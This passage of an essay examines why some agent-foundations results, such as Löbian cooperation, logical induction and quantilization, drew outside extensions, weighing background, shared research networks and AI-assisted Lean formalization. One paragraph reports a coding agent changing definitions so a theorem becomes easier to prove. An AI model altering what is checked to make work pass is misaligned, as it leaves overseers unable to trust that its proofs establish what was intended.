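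Other variations are likely to work but aren't very interesting. Giving traders more or less time makes the criterion stronger or weaker, but the argument stays much the same. Garrabrant and colleagues had already worked through several obvious variations, such as changing prices on finitely many days. The two groups that built something new had to replace a central part, either the sentences or the way bets pay. Those were substantial projects, so a score of 1 is, if anything, too high.

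### Why no factor works alone

Each factor has a counterexample. This would be expected from Fujimura's account, because her three levels have to fit together. Löbian cooperation eventually had all three levels. The task was to work out the result of a match, existing tools could do the calculations, and both game theorists and people worried about collusion between AI systems wanted the answers. Quantilization had manageable tasks and many people with the skills to do them, but machine learning researchers got the benefit from best-of-N without needing the theory. Logical induction had a nominal audience but few tasks of a manageable size.

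This reading is more plausible than any single-factor explanation, but it is harder to refute, because someone who already knows how a result fared can nearly always find a level that did or didn't fit to account for it.

### What an outsider shows to mathematicians

Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, wasn't trying to explain the difference in his 2026 survey, so his choice of results is useful here. He wanted results that would interest working mathematicians and problems they could start without experience in AI safety. Of the five results, he picked FairBot, and he states the theorem, derives it from Löb's theorem in a paragraph and attaches the first of his eight open problems. He gives logical induction one paragraph, as a possible method for an agent that faces an unfamiliar program and has no proof yet. Quantilizers, reflective oracles and tiling agents don't appear.

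His choice matches the table on which result is easiest to take up. It also shows why requiring little background isn't always an advantage. A mathematician who has read Taylor's two-step proof may feel that nothing is left to prove. FairBot has a surprising theorem with a short proof, but it also leaves a hard question about how long the proof search must be.

Levine's judgment is not fully independent. He thanks Vincent Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author, for comments on an early draft. He also had the AI model Claude Opus 4 summarise about 100 AI safety papers and write a first draft, which he edited extensively, so the selection depends partly on which papers he gave it. His omission of the other three results is weaker evidence than his inclusion of FairBot, because he may not have come across them.

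### Five cases and four factors

One can find a formula that gets every result right:

extensions = background + 2 × academic question + open problems − 3.

The formula reproduces the whole column of outside extensions and implies that room for small changes makes no difference. But the fit is not evidence for this, because the formula has five adjustable numbers, four weights and a constant, and there are only five results. With the scores in the table, some choice of these numbers would fit any five outcomes. Raising logical induction's count from 1 to 2, to give credit for the mixed paper on bounded rationality, makes the weight on room for small changes negative, which would mean that easy follow-up papers discourage outside researchers.

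The factors also overlap. An established field supplies precise problems, as it did for the oracles, and a precise problem usually comes with assumptions that researchers can change. Whoever assigns the scores also already knows which results outsiders extended. If ten people had published variations on logical induction, it would seem obvious that the result left room for small changes.

A fairer test would score newer results now, before anyone extends them, and count the extensions in ten years. Levine mentions two results that could be used. Natural latents are conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that predict equally well must translate into each other. Condensation is a theory of how an agent's concepts arise from its predictions.

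Shared networks may be an even bigger problem. Five of the ten outside extensions have a link to Conitzer or Hutter. Oesterheld, who works with Conitzer, wrote two of them. Hutter co-wrote the papers by Everitt and colleagues and by Meulemans and colleagues, and he is also a co-author of Wyeth, Kusum's mentor. Without these five, Löbian cooperation has two extensions, reflective oracles have none, and quantilization, logical induction and tiling have one each. The original results also share authors. DBLP lists Jessica Taylor as an author of papers on reflective oracles, quantilization and logical induction, and she wrote the grain of truth paper with Leike, who worked in Hutter's field. Much of the pattern could therefore come from the tastes of two research groups.

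The remaining Löbian extensions, by Berns and by Duclaux and colleagues, are from 2026. Both are formalizations in Lean, so new tools may have changed how much effort such work takes.

### Cheaper proofs

Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, statements and overall structure of their library. With AI agents writing most of the code, the project took about two months. A sceptical reader doesn't need to follow that code, only to read ten definitions and the wording of each theorem, and to trust Lean and an existing library of logic. The team still had to know enough logic to choose a proof system in which their symmetry argument would work.

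AI systems have also begun to do the work of expert readers. According to Levine, Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in one night in July 2026, and he had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check them. Sol found that Critch's proof of the bounded Löb theorem, published in a journal in 2019, was incomplete, and it suggested a fix. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Newcomers who once needed a logician's help to trust such a proof can now get much of that help from AI.

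Researchers could use the same tools on the other results. The Manifund funding proposal *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* names quantilizers and logical induction as candidates. The proposer, who trained as a mathematician, would write the definitions and theorem statements by hand and leave most of the proofs to AI. Lean can check a proof but not whether a definition means what its author intended, and the proposer had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. The proposer also concedes that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than proofs.

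This suggests a way to separate two of the explanations. If the required background kept outsiders away from logical induction, they should start to extend it now that machines can write and check the proofs. If they stayed away because there were too few small, precise problems, even a complete Lean version could go unused. The one large case so far favours the second explanation, because Duclaux and colleagues chose a subject that already had a list of problems, but they were also motivated by concern about AI systems colluding. If AI systems learn to turn vague questions into precise ones as readily as they write proofs, both obstacles will shrink, and it will be hard to tell which one mattered.
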